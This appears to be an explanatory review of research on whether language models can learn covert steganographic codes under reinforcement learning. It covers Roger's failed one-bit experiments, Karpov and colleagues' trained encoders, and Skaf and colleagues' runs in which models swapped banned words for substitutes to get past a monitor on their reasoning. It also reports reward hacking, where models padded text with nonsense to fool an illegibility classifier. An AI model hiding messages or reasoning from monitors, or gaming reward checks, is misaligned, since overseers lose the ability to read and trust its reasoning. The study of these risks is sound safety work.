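Transformers have particular trouble with functions that depend on all their inputs. Researchers measure this dependence by average sensitivity, which is the number of inputs that would each change the answer if flipped on its own, averaged over all possible input strings. With 25 yes-or-no inputs, a constant answer has an average sensitivity of 0, a copy of one input has 1, a majority vote has about 4, and parity has 25.

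Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that on long inputs, a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function only at a sharp minimum, a setting of the weights that works but where even a tiny change causes large errors. In their experiments on strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness increased with length for parity. For majority and copying the first bit, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely increased. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) makes a related argument, linking functions that combine more inputs to greater curvature.

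Models still learned parity for 25 bits in dozens of Hahn and Rofin's runs. Their theorem concerns the limit of very long inputs, and they leave open whether it extends to decoders, the kind of transformer behind most language models. It also has little bearing on codes that use only a few words, because a receiver reading a two-choice code is sensitive to only two choices, however long the description gets.

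Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* by studying what fraction of possible weights compute a given function. They proved that for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some strings on which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such strings, so random weights almost never compute it. But copying the first bit has none either, and their transformers learned that reliably at moderate lengths. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to which codes a model could learn in texts of ordinary length.

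In their experiments, transformers learned majority but not parity, and the results were similar for sparse parities, which depend on only a few inputs. That seems to conflict with the successes Barak and colleagues reported. Transformers can probably learn sparse parity, but not reliably. In *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026), transformers learned a parity of four bits out of 20 in some of 300 runs, even when the training inputs contained errors, but a large share of runs failed.

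Peters and colleagues also trained transformers on noisy data that a simpler, much less sensitive function predicted almost as well as the true function did. The transformers learned the simpler function. Adding a penalty on low sensitivity let them learn the true one, but only when the penalty was within a narrow range.

This suggests one way that models could end up dropping the information. A complete code earns far more reward than dropping, but a code that the models have barely begun to learn earns almost the same. At that stage, even a modest preference for simple solutions could lead them to drop the information instead of learning the code. The flat reward and the simplicity bias may therefore reinforce each other, which makes it hard to tell from a failed run which of them was responsible.

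### Teaching a code by example

Researchers can separate the difficulty of learning a code from the difficulty of discovering one by showing a model finished examples. *StegoBench* (2026) tests whether supervised fine-tuning can teach language models 18 known schemes for hiding information in text. In this kind of training, the model learns word by word from correct outputs, so it doesn't have to invent a code or stumble on one that earns a reward.

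The training succeeded when encoding consisted of local choices between words. The bit error rate, or the share of hidden bits that were wrong, was between 0.007 and 0.032 for one word-based scheme and between 0.002 and 0.017 for another. Guessing would give 0.5. Even the highest of these rates is low enough for sending a single bit about a car. But at that rate, a 32-bit message would arrive intact only about 35% of the time, if errors are independent.

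Schemes that required the model to control a text's structure or word statistics were far less reliable. Several schemes that generate text from scratch collapsed during training. Model size was not the main factor, and small and mid-sized models often matched larger ones on the schemes that worked. One plausible reason for the difference in reliability is that a local choice has an identifiable right word at a particular place, whereas a structural property depends on many choices at once.

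Success with examples shows that a network can represent a code and that training can reach it. Reinforcement learning might still not find the code, because the examples supply the information that a sparse reward leaves out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured how much such information can matter. They gave a network several images of sloping lines and asked whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd. A network that also received each line's slope as a training label did better after 2,500 steps than one that received only the final answer did after 20,000. With enough images, training on the final answer alone made no progress.

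If models fail to learn a code from examples, they are less likely to develop the same code without them. But models that are free to choose would probably settle on an easier code, so their failure to learn a difficult one reveals little about whether they would communicate secretly at all. The training method may also have caused the failures. In *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography*, extra layers attached to a frozen language model learned a statistical code when trained with an objective designed for the purpose. The failures in *StegoBench* therefore don't reflect a limit on what networks can represent.

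Reinforcement learning can even succeed where imitation alone fails. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes transformers trained to imitate a mixture of short answers and long worked solutions to a parity problem. When the problem had 50 bits and few of the examples were worked solutions, the transformers failed with imitation alone but succeeded after further training with reinforcement learning. These models had seen some worked solutions, whereas a model inventing its own code would have none to learn from.

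Writing out the steps makes parity much easier. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to update a running answer after each bit, and the minima stayed flat even at lengths of around 300. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) cites a proof that transformers can solve a parity of k bits in about log k reasoning steps. This is less useful to a model whose reasoning is monitored. If the receiver decodes the description step by step in writing, its last step states whether the car has crashed, which the monitor penalises.

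### The pull of ordinary meanings

Pretraining, a language model's initial training on a large body of text, has already given most phrases a meaning. In the toy model's terms, y starts close to 1 for an ordinary phrase such as "replaced after an impact" and close to 0 for an opening about the tyres.

Anwar and colleagues' loan model, which conveyed nationality through its tone, fits this account. The same tendency also seems to apply to actual codes. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) reports that models learned a code better when it followed the relationships between words in their internal representations than when it was arbitrary.

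The KL penalty further favors dropping over coding, because it penalizes unusual wording more. If the reference model uses an opening with probability q, using it every time produces a divergence of ln(1/q). Suppose the sender marks crashed cars with an opening it would normally use 1% of the time. The divergence is about 4.6 for a crashed car and close to zero for an undamaged one, or 2.3 on average. With a penalty coefficient of 0.2, the sender loses 0.46 per car, almost all of the half point it gains by conveying the information.

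A covert code also requires the receiver to change, from declining half the time to deciding with certainty. This adds a penalty of 0.14 to the sender's 0.46, and the total of 0.60 makes the code worse than dropping the fact. An equally rare phrase with an ordinary meaning carries the same 0.46 penalty for the sender, but almost none for the receiver, which already responds to it correctly, so rewording is still slightly better than dropping. Leaving out the open statement may also carry a penalty, but senders have to leave it out whether they drop, reword or encode the fact.

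At a coefficient of 0.001, the total KL penalty on the code falls to about 0.003, which is too small to matter once the code works. A light KL penalty may favour common wordings over rare ones, but it can't explain why a simple code fails to appear. There seems to be no experiment that separates the penalty's effect on codes from the effect of pretraining.

### Codes that add up small cues

The results on parity are much less reassuring because a useful code doesn't have to resemble parity. Mentioning tyres first to signal a crash only copies one bit into one choice of wording, which is about as easy as a non-constant function can be.

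Networks are also good at using weak statistical cues, and a code can spread a single bit over many of them. Suppose crashed and undamaged cars lead the sender to slightly different wording in many places, and each choice alone indicates the right answer 55% of the time. A receiver that takes a majority vote of these choices gets more accurate as their number grows, while one that uses their parity gets less accurate. The table compares the two, assuming the choices are independent.

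| Number of wording choices | Majority vote, each choice 55% reliable | Parity, each choice 55% reliable | Majority vote, each choice 90% reliable | Parity, each choice 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 57% | 50% | 97% | 76% |
| 9 | 62% | 50% | 99.9% | 57% |
| 101 | 84% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) proposes measuring simplicity in a similar way, by how little a function's output changes when noise is added to all its inputs at once. The forum post *llms have the capacity for self imposed steganography* describes a code of this additive kind. Its author trained a language model to encode one bit, determined by the system prompt, by favouring some words over others in its text.

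Even codes that resemble parity may be easier to learn in real text than in theory. The hardness results assume that each input is equally likely to be yes or no, and *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* explains that an imbalance leaks information about which inputs matter. If the sender in the XOR table ends 70% of its descriptions with the price, whatever the car's history, then 70% of the tyres-first cars have crashed, and the receiver can do better than chance by looking only at the opening. It can learn what the ending means later. Few wording choices in ordinary text are split exactly evenly, so such leaks should be common.

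The simplicity bias therefore gives strong reason to doubt that networks will learn codes that combine many choices through parity, and the evidence from examples suggests that codes based on structure or careful statistical disguise are also hard to learn. Neither gives much reason to rule out a code that uses one word choice, many small shifts in wording, or associations the model already has. A network may well learn to ignore the crash history before it learns to copy it into the opening, but copying one bit is only slightly more complex than ignoring it.

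If training fails to produce even a code that simple, the two-sided reward problem is the more likely cause. The comparison with XOR in *Some negative steganography results* also fits that problem, because neither side's convention predicts the reward by itself.

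## What happened when researchers tried to train a one-bit covert signal?

In December 2023, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger published two failed attempts to get language models to develop the smallest possible covert code, a single bit. His forum post, *Some negative steganography results*, describes a couple of days' work on models that are now long out of date. It is still useful because Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, who ran one of the experiments, also tried versions in which the models did learn to communicate. Comparing those with the failed versions suggests what the failed ones lacked.

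The two had already taught a model to use such a code. *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* describes how they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, on examples in which 18 phrases conveyed one bit. The model learned to use the phrases, though they made the text look suspicious. Roger now wanted to know whether reinforcement learning could produce a code without examples to copy.

### Red reviews and blue reviews

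Roger's own experiment used GPT-2-large, a small language model, as the sender. He first fine-tuned it on texts that began "This review is red" or "This review is blue" and continued with a short movie review from IMDB. He picked the colour at random, so it had nothing to do with the review. In the main training stage, the model received a colour and the opening of a review, and wrote the rest.

The receiver was BERT, a model often used for sorting texts into categories. It saw the review without the sentence about colour and had to classify it as red or blue. The sender was rewarded for BERT's accuracy. Roger trained the sender with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method, and gave BERT ten updates on labelled reviews for every update of the sender. BERT had an easier task than the receiver in the car example because it learned from the correct answers rather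 than from a sparse reward.

Training ran for 200 steps of 128 reviews each, or 25,600 reviews in all. BERT's accuracy never rose above 50%. Neither reducing the KL penalty nor changing the number of BERT updates helped. Roger also tried using BERT's raw scores as the reward, which should give the sender partial credit for a faint signal.

The experiment had no monitor, so the sender could have written "blue" in every blue review, and BERT would soon have learned to detect the word. The sender found neither a secret code nor this open disclosure, which only requires copying a word from the prompt and is about as simple as a function of the colour can be. So a bias towards simple solutions seems unlikely to be the main explanation, though it may have contributed.

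The preparatory fine-tuning is a more likely explanation. It taught the sender to write reviews unrelated to the stated colour, so in the toy model's terms it pushed x towards zero before the reward had any effect. Film reviews also seldom need the words "red" and "blue". When either appeared, it would have been about as likely under one label as the other, so BERT could have learned nothing from it.

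The run may also have been too short. By the earlier estimate, 25,600 reviews would be enough to distinguish a link of strength 0.01 from noise, but far too few for one of strength 0.001. The estimate is only a rough guide here, because BERT learned differently from the receiver in the toy model.

BERT's constant retraining may have made it even harder for the sender to learn. Even a classifier that has learned nothing useful sorts texts by some arbitrary rule, and a sender could learn to satisfy that rule if it stayed the same. But BERT changed ten times between sender updates, so wording that earned a reward at one step might not have earned it at the next.

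### Hints about a user's age

Greenblatt's experiment used GPT-3.5-Turbo. OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't offer ordinary reinforcement learning, so he approximated it by repeatedly selecting good answers and training on them. Each round had three stages:

1. The model answered instructions that began with "I am under 40 years old" or "I am over 40 years old".
2. Greenblatt fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 500 of the answers to work out the user's age group from the instruction and the answer alone.
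3. He kept the answers for which this classifier was right and in which GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the monitor, found no obvious hint about age. He then fine-tuned the sender on 500 of those.

Performance levelled off after six rounds, and the classifier's accuracy was never significantly above 50%.

The procedure is roughly equivalent to giving a reward of 1 to an answer that conveys the age group unnoticed and 0 to any other. Answers with a reward of 0 don't affect the weights, so the sender learned only from accepted answers and was never pushed away from rejected ones. From each accepted answer, it would have learned mostly how to answer that instruction and very little about age.

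Another possible weakness is that the classifier judged the same answers it had trained on. In that case, it could have been right about many of them from memory, and selecting those answers would have taught the sender almost nothing about which wordings convey age.

An accuracy "not significantly above 50%" could also include a faint signal. On a test of 500 answers, 54% would be hard to tell from chance. In the toy model, the sender's and receiver's habits would each have a strength of about 0.28 at that accuracy, which is well past the slowest part of learning. However, the levelling off after six rounds is some evidence against a code that was still growing.

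### The versions that worked

Roger and Greenblatt ran three controls, which are comparison runs that change one feature of an experiment.

| Experiment | What changed | Link between the fact and the wording at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Nothing | None intended | Accuracy never above 50% |
| Reviews | Colour-related words inserted beforehand | Yes | BERT learned to predict the colour |
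| Reviews | Reward for positive sentiment | Not needed | Reviews quickly became more positive |
| Ages | Nothing | Obvious hints filtered out | Accuracy not significantly above 50% |
| Ages | Obvious hints allowed | Probably, through obvious hints | Accuracy above 70% |

In the most informative control, Roger changed only the preparatory fine-tuning, sometimes adding red-related words to red reviews and blue-related words to blue ones. During reinforcement learning, the sender began using those words more often, and BERT correctly learned to rely on them.

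This resembles the earlier proposal to start with a faint link to distinguish between the two main explanations for dropping information. In Roger's control, the reward strengthened the link, as we would expect if the obstacle is exploration. The inserted words gave BERT something to detect, and once BERT responded to them, the sender got more reward by using them more.

The control doesn't settle the matter, because it changed several things at once. It created a correlation, made the useful words common enough for the sender to sample them, and used words whose ordinary meanings already fit the colours. Inserting words unrelated to either colour would have shown whether the correlation is enough without the meaning. Roger also doesn't say how often he inserted the words, so we can't tell how weak a correlation could be and still grow.

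The sentiment control shows that PPO could change what the sender wrote, but the task was much easier than learning a covert signal. The standard for a positive review stayed the same throughout training, and the sender could make the same change to every review, whatever the colour. A harder control would have kept the fixed standard but rewarded positive reviews under one colour and negative reviews under the other. That would have tested whether the sender could learn its half of a code when the receiver's half was already in place.

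In the age experiment, the sender often used obvious hints once the ban on them was removed. A model told that the user is over 40 will probably adapt some of its answers, for instance by mentioning retirement in advice about savings. So age and wording were likely linked from the start, and GPT-4-Turbo's filter removed the clearest part of that link.

This makes the age experiment the better example of dropping. The model conveyed the information when nothing prevented it. When it could no longer do so openly, it ended up conveying almost nothing, although a subtler signal would have met the selection rule. The sender of film reviews had nothing to drop because it had never conveyed the colour.

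But the cause is harder to identify in the age experiment. The filter removed both the initial link and the simplest ways of expressing the fact, and either change could have caused the failure.

Roger explains this by comparison with XOR. He argues that neural networks don't use XOR-like features unless they have to and the optimisation is strong enough. Seeding one convention beforehand means the sender and receiver no longer have to find a matching pair. They only have to strengthen a feature that already predicts the answer, which is much closer to learning a linear function.

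### Was the training at fault?

Roger had little experience with reinforcement learning, and he wrote that the results were not strong evidence about whether steganography would emerge naturally. He thought it very likely that a better set-up, such as those AI companies use or simply a longer run, would teach a model to pass on one bit. He concluded that hiding a bit is harder than simple reinforcement learning tasks, and that other people without much experience would probably fail too if they tried something similar. He had heard of others who had tried and failed, but they hadn't published their results.

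A long comment under *Some negative steganography results* questioned even the second conclusion. Models the size of BERT and GPT-2 readily exploit accidental patterns in their training data, as the seeded reviews confirmed, and a one-bit code is hardly more complicated than those patterns. The commenter found it implausible that GPT-3.5 couldn't learn one. In the commenter's view, the experiments lacked a positive control, a version that did produce steganography. If every attempt fails, even with the simplest code, either language models have a remarkable limitation or the experiments are flawed.

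The comment also suggested what might have gone wrong. Roger used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and its limits, together with the KL penalty, could have suppressed a faint signal. OpenAI's fine-tuning service might have had a similar effect, but nobody outside the company knew what it did. The commenter proposed finding a set-up that works, then testing whether the code needs huge batches, very long training, no regularisation (penalties or limits that hold a model close to its starting point), no earlier fine-tuning, or two models that learn together.

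Much of this was conceded in a reply about the GPT-3.5 experiment. According to the reply, the "poor man's RL" was quite weak and perhaps badly tuned, which was probably the main problem, and the fine-tuning service could also have contributed. The control supports this. With hints allowed, the sender could have brought accuracy close to 100% by stating the user's age group in every answer, but accuracy got only somewhat past 70%. We shouldn't expect a training procedure that misses such an easy solution to find a subtle code.

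The objection is less convincing for the film reviews. When Roger inserted the colour words, the sender, BERT and the reward worked together as intended, which rules out most simple bugs, such as a reward with the wrong sign or a classifier that couldn't learn. But the commenter is right that this control produced open hints, not a covert code. It also couldn't reveal a fault that affects only faint signals, such as a penalty strong enough to suppress them. Roger's attempt with a reduced KL penalty makes that fault less likely but doesn't rule it out.

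Considering the proposed checks resolves some of the disagreement. If a code emerged after a hundred times as many reviews, the commenter and Roger would both be right, since Roger's run would have been too short and a hidden bit would be hard to learn. The result would count against Roger if a modest change, such as adjusting one setting, made the code appear within the same 25,600 reviews.

In a note added in October 2024, Roger reports that *Hidden in Plain Text*, a 2024 study, did obtain covert signals in similar settings. Roger suggests that, besides the study's better training, its hidden content may have been more naturally related to the surrounding text.

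### Sixteen messages instead of two

Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025) had more success in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train models to develop their own covert schemes. In their colors experiment, an encoder turns a message into an ordinary text, and a decoder tries to recover the message from the text. Training rewards accurate decoding and updates the weights for both roles. As in Roger's experiments, the models were rewarded directly for communicating, not for some other task that hidden communication would have helped with.

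The trained models, which were open-source, reached an accuracy of up to 60% on messages of four bits. Four bits can distinguish 16 equally likely messages, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. An accuracy of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the four bits got through, since a wrong guess may still carry some information. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives a minimum:

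4 − h(0.4) − 0.4 · log₂ 15 ≈ 1.5 bits

Here h(0.4), about 0.97, is the uncertainty about whether the decoder was wrong, and the last term is the most uncertainty that can remain about the message when the decoder was wrong. So at least 1.5 bits got through on average, more than the single bit that Roger couldn't get models to send. But this is a best result, so we can infer little from it about how often a training run would succeed.

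It is less clear how well the messages were hidden. The team also asked commercial models to hide messages, without training them further, and measured their "undetected accuracy", which counts a message only if it escapes notice. The best result was 65% with 24 bits, enough to pick out one of about 17 million messages. For the trained models, the team describes perfectly secure transmission of larger messages as a possibility.

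Perfect security is a much stronger property than escaping notice, because a message that one monitor misses may be obvious to another. *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* gives the usual definition of perfect security, which requires a KL divergence of zero between the distributions of texts with a hidden message and texts without one. No monitor, however capable, could tell the two apart.

Karpov and colleagues call the abilities of current models "rudimentary", both in how much they can hide and in how securely. They found that models did markedly better when given an explicit algorithm for hiding the message, which fits the view that finding a shared scheme is a large part of the difficulty. The higher score of the commercial models is also consistent with this view, but they may simply have been more capable than the open ones.

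The result is modest enough that *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* lists the study both among the few publications that showed rudimentary or one-bit hiding and, elsewhere, among attempts with negative results, along with Roger's.

This training may have worked where Roger's didn't because the models or the training were better. The models may also have started with a usable link between messages and words. Karpov and colleagues describe the encoder and decoder as having the same weights, so whatever a model associates with a message when it writes, it is likely to associate with that message when it reads. If the messages were colours, as the experiment's name suggests, ordinary language would have supplied associations such as fire, roses and the sea. In Roger's experiment, the sender had learned to ignore the colour, and the receiver was a separate model.

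Game theorists call such associations focal points, options that each side expects the other to choose by default. They let a sender and a receiver agree on a code without earlier contact, but a monitor trained on similar text can guess them too. A decoder may correctly get "red" from a text about roses and fire engines 60% of the time, but an untrained copy of the model might do equally well, which would make the steganographic gap zero. In the age experiment, GPT-4-Turbo's filter removed exactly the signals that such a monitor would recognise, which left the classifier almost nothing to learn from.

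## What happens when a model's written reasoning is penalised?

When a model reasons in writing, the same network writes each step and reads it back, so no separate receiver has to learn a code. The model can also already solve the problem in plain words before the penalty applies. If covert codes usually fail because two parties can't find a common convention, banning words from a chain of thought should produce substitutes more readily than Roger's 2023 experiments did. Skaf and colleagues tried this in three tasks and found substitutes in all three. But many of the substitutes kept an ordinary meaning, and the model sometimes stopped reasoning altogether unless the researchers prevented it.

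### Three tasks with forbidden words

In each task, the model earned reward for a correct final answer and lost reward for using forbidden strings in its reasoning. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, a forum post about the same project, describes the arithmetic and coin-flip runs in more detail. Both runs used Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion weights. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, and a regex served as the monitor for forbidden strings. The prompt contained no instruction to use a code.

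The arithmetic task was multiplication, which the model solved by breaking the numbers into parts. It normally wrote an asterisk for "multiplied by". When the researchers banned the asterisk, it wrote "times". In another run, they banned seven strings, including "times" and "x", and the model used the typesetting command for a raised dot. They then asked ChatGPT for a long list of alternatives and banned about 70 strings. The model used a character that looks like an asterisk but is a different symbol to a computer.

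All of these replacements already meant multiplication to both the model and human readers, so the model didn't have to learn a code. A quick test with logic puzzles about invented creatures had a similar result. When the researchers banned the made-up word "tumpus", the model added a letter and kept reasoning about the "tumpsus".

The penalty was harder to avoid by rewording in the coin-flip task, because English has few other everyday names for the sides of a coin. The model had to track which side was showing through a series of steps, and the monitor penalised "Heads", "Tails", "H" and "T". In several successful runs, the model wrote S for heads and D for tails. One run used P and D, another R and L, and one used characters that merely look like H and T.

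In many other runs, the model found no way around the monitor. When the researchers ran their final settings three times, changing only the random seed, just one run reached the highest reward. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 1% to 91%. The researchers had also tuned the settings to help the model find a substitute, so the rate under ordinary training could be lower.

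The third task tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe. Its questions require keeping track of several named people, and the monitor penalised certain names. The model learned to write substitutes for them, and it also replaced names that training had never penalised.

This generalisation is the most notable of the three results. A model that had learned a separate replacement for each banned name would have none for a new name, so this model must have learned something closer to a general rule for names. Testing it on new names would not bring the plain reasoning back. It isn't surprising that the change spread from some names to the rest, though, because language models learn to treat names as a class long before this kind of training.

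### Did the new letters carry the reasoning?

A correct answer after a row of S's and D's doesn't show that the model used the letters. The coin's final side depends only on whether the number of flips is odd or even. Schulz and colleagues point out that a transformer can in principle work this out in parallel, without writing intermediate steps. Most of the frontier models they tested could nearly solve the task with no written reasoning.

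Skaf and colleagues therefore checked whether changing the letters changed the answer. They took a trained model that wrote R for heads and L for tails, supplied the beginning of its reasoning, and let it continue. Over 320 samples, the model scored 98% both with nothing supplied and with only the label "Flip 1:" supplied. Accuracy fell to 56% when they added the letter R after the label, and to 55% when they added L.

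A drop to nearly 50% is about as large as this test could produce. If both sides are equally likely after the first flip, a fixed letter is correct for half the puzzles. A model that always trusted the letter would get nearly all of that half right and nearly all of the other half wrong. Accuracies of 56% and 55% therefore imply that the model answered correctly in only about 14% and 12% of the puzzles where the letter was false.

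Another interpretation is that the unexpected letter confused the model and left it guessing, which would also produce about 50%. The researchers read some of the answers and found that the model seemed to continue as though the supplied letter were correct. That supports the first interpretation, but a count of how often a false letter produced exactly the opposite answer would have been more convincing.

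Another objection, from a reader's comment under the forum post, is that the letters S and D might stand for "same" and "different". A regex would miss that, but the model might notice it if it were acting as the monitor. If so, the model would have reworded its reasoning rather than learned a covert code.

There is some evidence for this. With H and T banned, the remaining 24 letters can form 552 ordered pairs. Runs that chose letters arbitrarily would seldom pick the same pair, yet several used S and D. The researchers also thought that the model in the prefilling test sometimes used S to mean that the coin was still on the same side. When they supplied S as its first letter, accuracy fell to 50%. R and L might have come from "right" and "left", although nobody tested this. P and D have no obvious connection to the sides of a coin, but that pair appeared in only one run.

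The meaning of S also matters. If S means "the same side as at the start", then S and D identify the side just as well as "heads" and "tails" do. If it means "the same side as one step ago", the letters only repeat the puzzle's instructions, and the model still has to work out the running total internally. The prefilling test doesn't show which meaning applies in the S and D runs, because the researchers ran it on a model that used R and L.

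Readers can still recognise a numbered list of flips, whatever the letters meant, and Schulz and colleagues describe these models' reasoning as legible. The coin-flip runs are good evidence that a model can learn to reason with new symbols under a penalty, but little evidence that it can disguise what it is doing.

### Models that stopped reasoning

Before training, the model writes long answers that mention heads and tails many times. It can avoid the penalty by finding a replacement for every mention or by writing less. The forum post reports that if the penalty on single letters began too early, the reasoning could shrink to almost nothing, and the model then failed at the task. Skaf and colleagues had to penalise short answers to stop the reasoning from collapsing.

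A model is especially likely to abandon a long answer because the penalties add up. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and each forbidden string subtracts 0.03. A model that uses 20 of them scores only 0.4 even if it is always correct, while a model that writes nothing and guesses scores 0.5 on average. If the model first learns to solve the puzzle with only six forbidden strings, it scores 0.82, which is better than guessing. The researchers let the model learn the task and shorten its reasoning before they applied the full penalty.

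Once a model has dropped the reasoning, it can't easily recover it. Writing the reasoning in plain words again brings back the penalty. The model also no longer writes forbidden words that it could replace one at a time, so to use a code it would have to produce several unfamiliar steps together and understand them all. Dropping the reasoning can therefore prevent the model from finding a better solution later.

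The theory-of-mind task went wrong in another way when the researchers added the task reward and the penalty for names together. The model produced random tokens that weren't names instead of attempting the question. It could avoid the whole penalty this way, which raised the summed reward even when the answer was worthless.

Training can remove that incentive by applying the penalty only to correct answers. *Mellum2*'s developers did this for a different purpose, to stop the model from filling its ordinary answers with words such as "wait" and "hmm". According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the training reduced the reward for correct answers that contained these words, so the model couldn't gain by avoiding them in wrong answers. Near the end of training, maths answers contained 0.6 such words on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the measures to make answers concise.

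Part of that fall came from shorter answers. The number per 1,000 characters fell from 0.75 to 0.21, a much smaller reduction. There is also no evidence that the model needed these words to reach its answers, so it may have had nothing to replace. The example shows that a penalty can remove a verbal habit from a production model without making it give up the task, but not how the model would have responded if it had needed the words.

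In the successful theory-of-mind run, the model needed the names. It almost stopped using them, and its performance on the task fell. Later it began to use substitutes, and its performance recovered. The toy model of the used cars predicts the same order, because disclosure of the crash history stops long before a code is strong enough to help.

So dropping the information can be a temporary stage in training or its final result. Further training wouldn't necessarily help every model recover, because recovery required a model that was still attempting the task. The model trained on the simple sum of rewards wasn't attempting it.

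A limit on length creates a similar choice. A model could compress its reasoning into a dense private shorthand, or it could reason less. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes experiments meant to produce the shorthand. The researchers trained a model with about 7 billion weights on maths problems, rewarding it for correct answers and for keeping close to a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

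In a short training run, the model cut its answers to about 270 tokens on problems with a limit of 10 and got 86.5% of them right, compared with 88.8% on problems with a limit of 500. In a longer run, the researchers gradually lowered the limit until answers averaged about 180 tokens, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The remaining reasoning was generally legible, and the researchers found no good examples of useful shorthand.

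With a limit of 50 tokens on every problem, the model mostly stopped calculating and adjusted its answers to be exactly the right length. In one problem, a runner finished a 200-metre race in 18 seconds and won by 7 seconds, and the model had to work out how many metres ahead he was. It wrote that the speeds and the time difference were known, then repeated that the answer was 14 metres, although the correct answer is 56.

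The reward partly caused this, because it penalised even small departures from the limit. On long runs, the model got closer to the length limit but became less accurate, sometimes so much that its total reward fell. Allowing some leeway around the limit helped somewhat, so these runs don't show that a shorthand was impossible to learn. But the model did give up useful reasoning, even though training didn't restrict which words it could use.

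### The coin-flip runs that stalled

The coin-flip failures are surprising because the model could have improved its reward by changing a single letter. In some runs, it had already shortened its reasoning to a list such as "Flip 1: H, Flip 2: T", and then it stopped improving.

Suppose there are six flips and each forbidden letter lowers the reward by 0.05. Writing the whole list in H's and T's lowers it by 0.3, and replacing one H with a permitted letter reduces that penalty to 0.25. Each further replacement also improves the reward, so the model can develop a code gradually instead of inventing a complete one first. If it replaces every H and leaves every T, it can still tell the two sides apart, and it can replace the T's later.

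The model stalled on the coin-flip task because it almost never tried another letter, even though a small change could have earned reward. In the used-car code, by contrast, a small change by the sender earns nothing until the receiver responds.

However, changing a letter helps only if the model can still follow its own reasoning. If it lost track of the coin and had to guess, it would lose half a point on average, ten times the penalty for one forbidden letter. In this example, the change is worthwhile only if the model loses track less than 10% of the time. The slope could therefore be small or even negative for a model that relies heavily on H and T.

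But the model seems to have had little difficulty understanding new symbols. When one sentence in the researchers' prompt told it to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, it learned to do so quickly and consistently, even though the words have no fixed connection to a coin. Without that prompt, the model probably had no reason to write such symbols.

The researchers also added worked solutions that already used substitutes to the batches of answers the model trained on. The model learned faster when these solutions made up a larger share of the batch. In the runs that succeeded without them, the monitor's part of the reward often stayed level for a while and then rose sharply, as if the model had suddenly found something that worked.

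Neither result alone identifies the obstacle. A flat reward can also produce a long plateau and then a sudden rise, and worked solutions would help a model stuck where the reward is uninformative as well as one that never samples the right letter. The best reason to blame sampling is that the reward gave credit for each forbidden letter removed.

Training on a narrow task makes this kind of failure more likely. As the model gets better at the puzzles, it settles on one way of writing the solution and tries fewer alternatives. In early failed runs, its outputs came to vary very little. The researchers responded by making the outputs less predictable, introducing the penalty in stages, and shaping it so that removing just the last few letters still earned a worthwhile reward. They didn't test which of these changes mattered.

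A larger training run might find the missing letter without such help, since it would include many more samples. A larger model might too, although a few quick runs with a 7-billion-weight model gave similar results. Better exploration methods could also help. The coin-flip runs show that removing the need for a second party doesn't make a code easy to find, but not how long the difficulty would last in much larger-scale training.

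### Rewarding reasoning that nobody can read

Replacing two coin names is a small change to very simple reasoning. In October 2025, Roger published *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty*, which describes an attempt to get a model to develop a more general code for mathematics. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion weights, on 7,500 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Roger rewarded it for correct answers and for reasoning that didn't look like readable mathematics.

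A second language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated how illegible the reasoning was, from 0 to 1. Ordinary algebra received 0, and a string of random characters received 1. A solution with most of its vowels missing and a sentence about pleasant weather both received 0.41. Partly unreadable text earned partial credit. The prompt told the first model that its reasoning could be strange and didn't need to make sense to people.

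Roger also tried different ways of combining the two goals. The table gives the reward in three idealised cases. In all three, the answer is in the required format, and the illegibility rating is 0 for readable text and 1 for unreadable text.

| Run | Classifier | Readable and correct | Unreadable and wrong | Unreadable and correct | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weaker | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | To fool the classifier |
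| B | Stronger | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Useless illegible text |
| C | Weaker | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Useless illegible text |
| D | Weaker | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Correct, legible reasoning |

In every run, reasoning that was both unreadable and useful would have earned the highest reward, but the model never learned to produce it. Training lasted up to about 4,000 steps, during which the model wrote roughly 4 million answers containing a billion tokens.

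In run A, the model wrote a long stretch of nonsense and then solved the problem in plain English. The classifier rated the whole text highly illegible, although Roger had told it to ignore padding. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* describes a similar outcome in separate runs that had no length limits and rewarded a model for moving away from its original behaviour. The model often left its reasoning intact and added hundreds of repeated or random symbols after it.

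In run B, Roger's classifier first picked out the lines most like normal mathematics and then rated those lines, so padding no longer helped. The model's text became unreadable, but it was nearly the same for every problem, so it can't have contained much working. Run C started with a stricter rule that gave no reward for text that wasn't illegible enough, and it ended with equally useless text.

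The number of correct answers in these two runs rose slowly. Roger attributes most of that to the model getting better at answering without any reasoning and memorising some of the training problems. The model did slightly better than one trained to answer immediately, for reasons he couldn't identify, but the gap didn't grow. Even the longest of these runs never came close to the accuracy that a model with readable reasoning reached after very little training.

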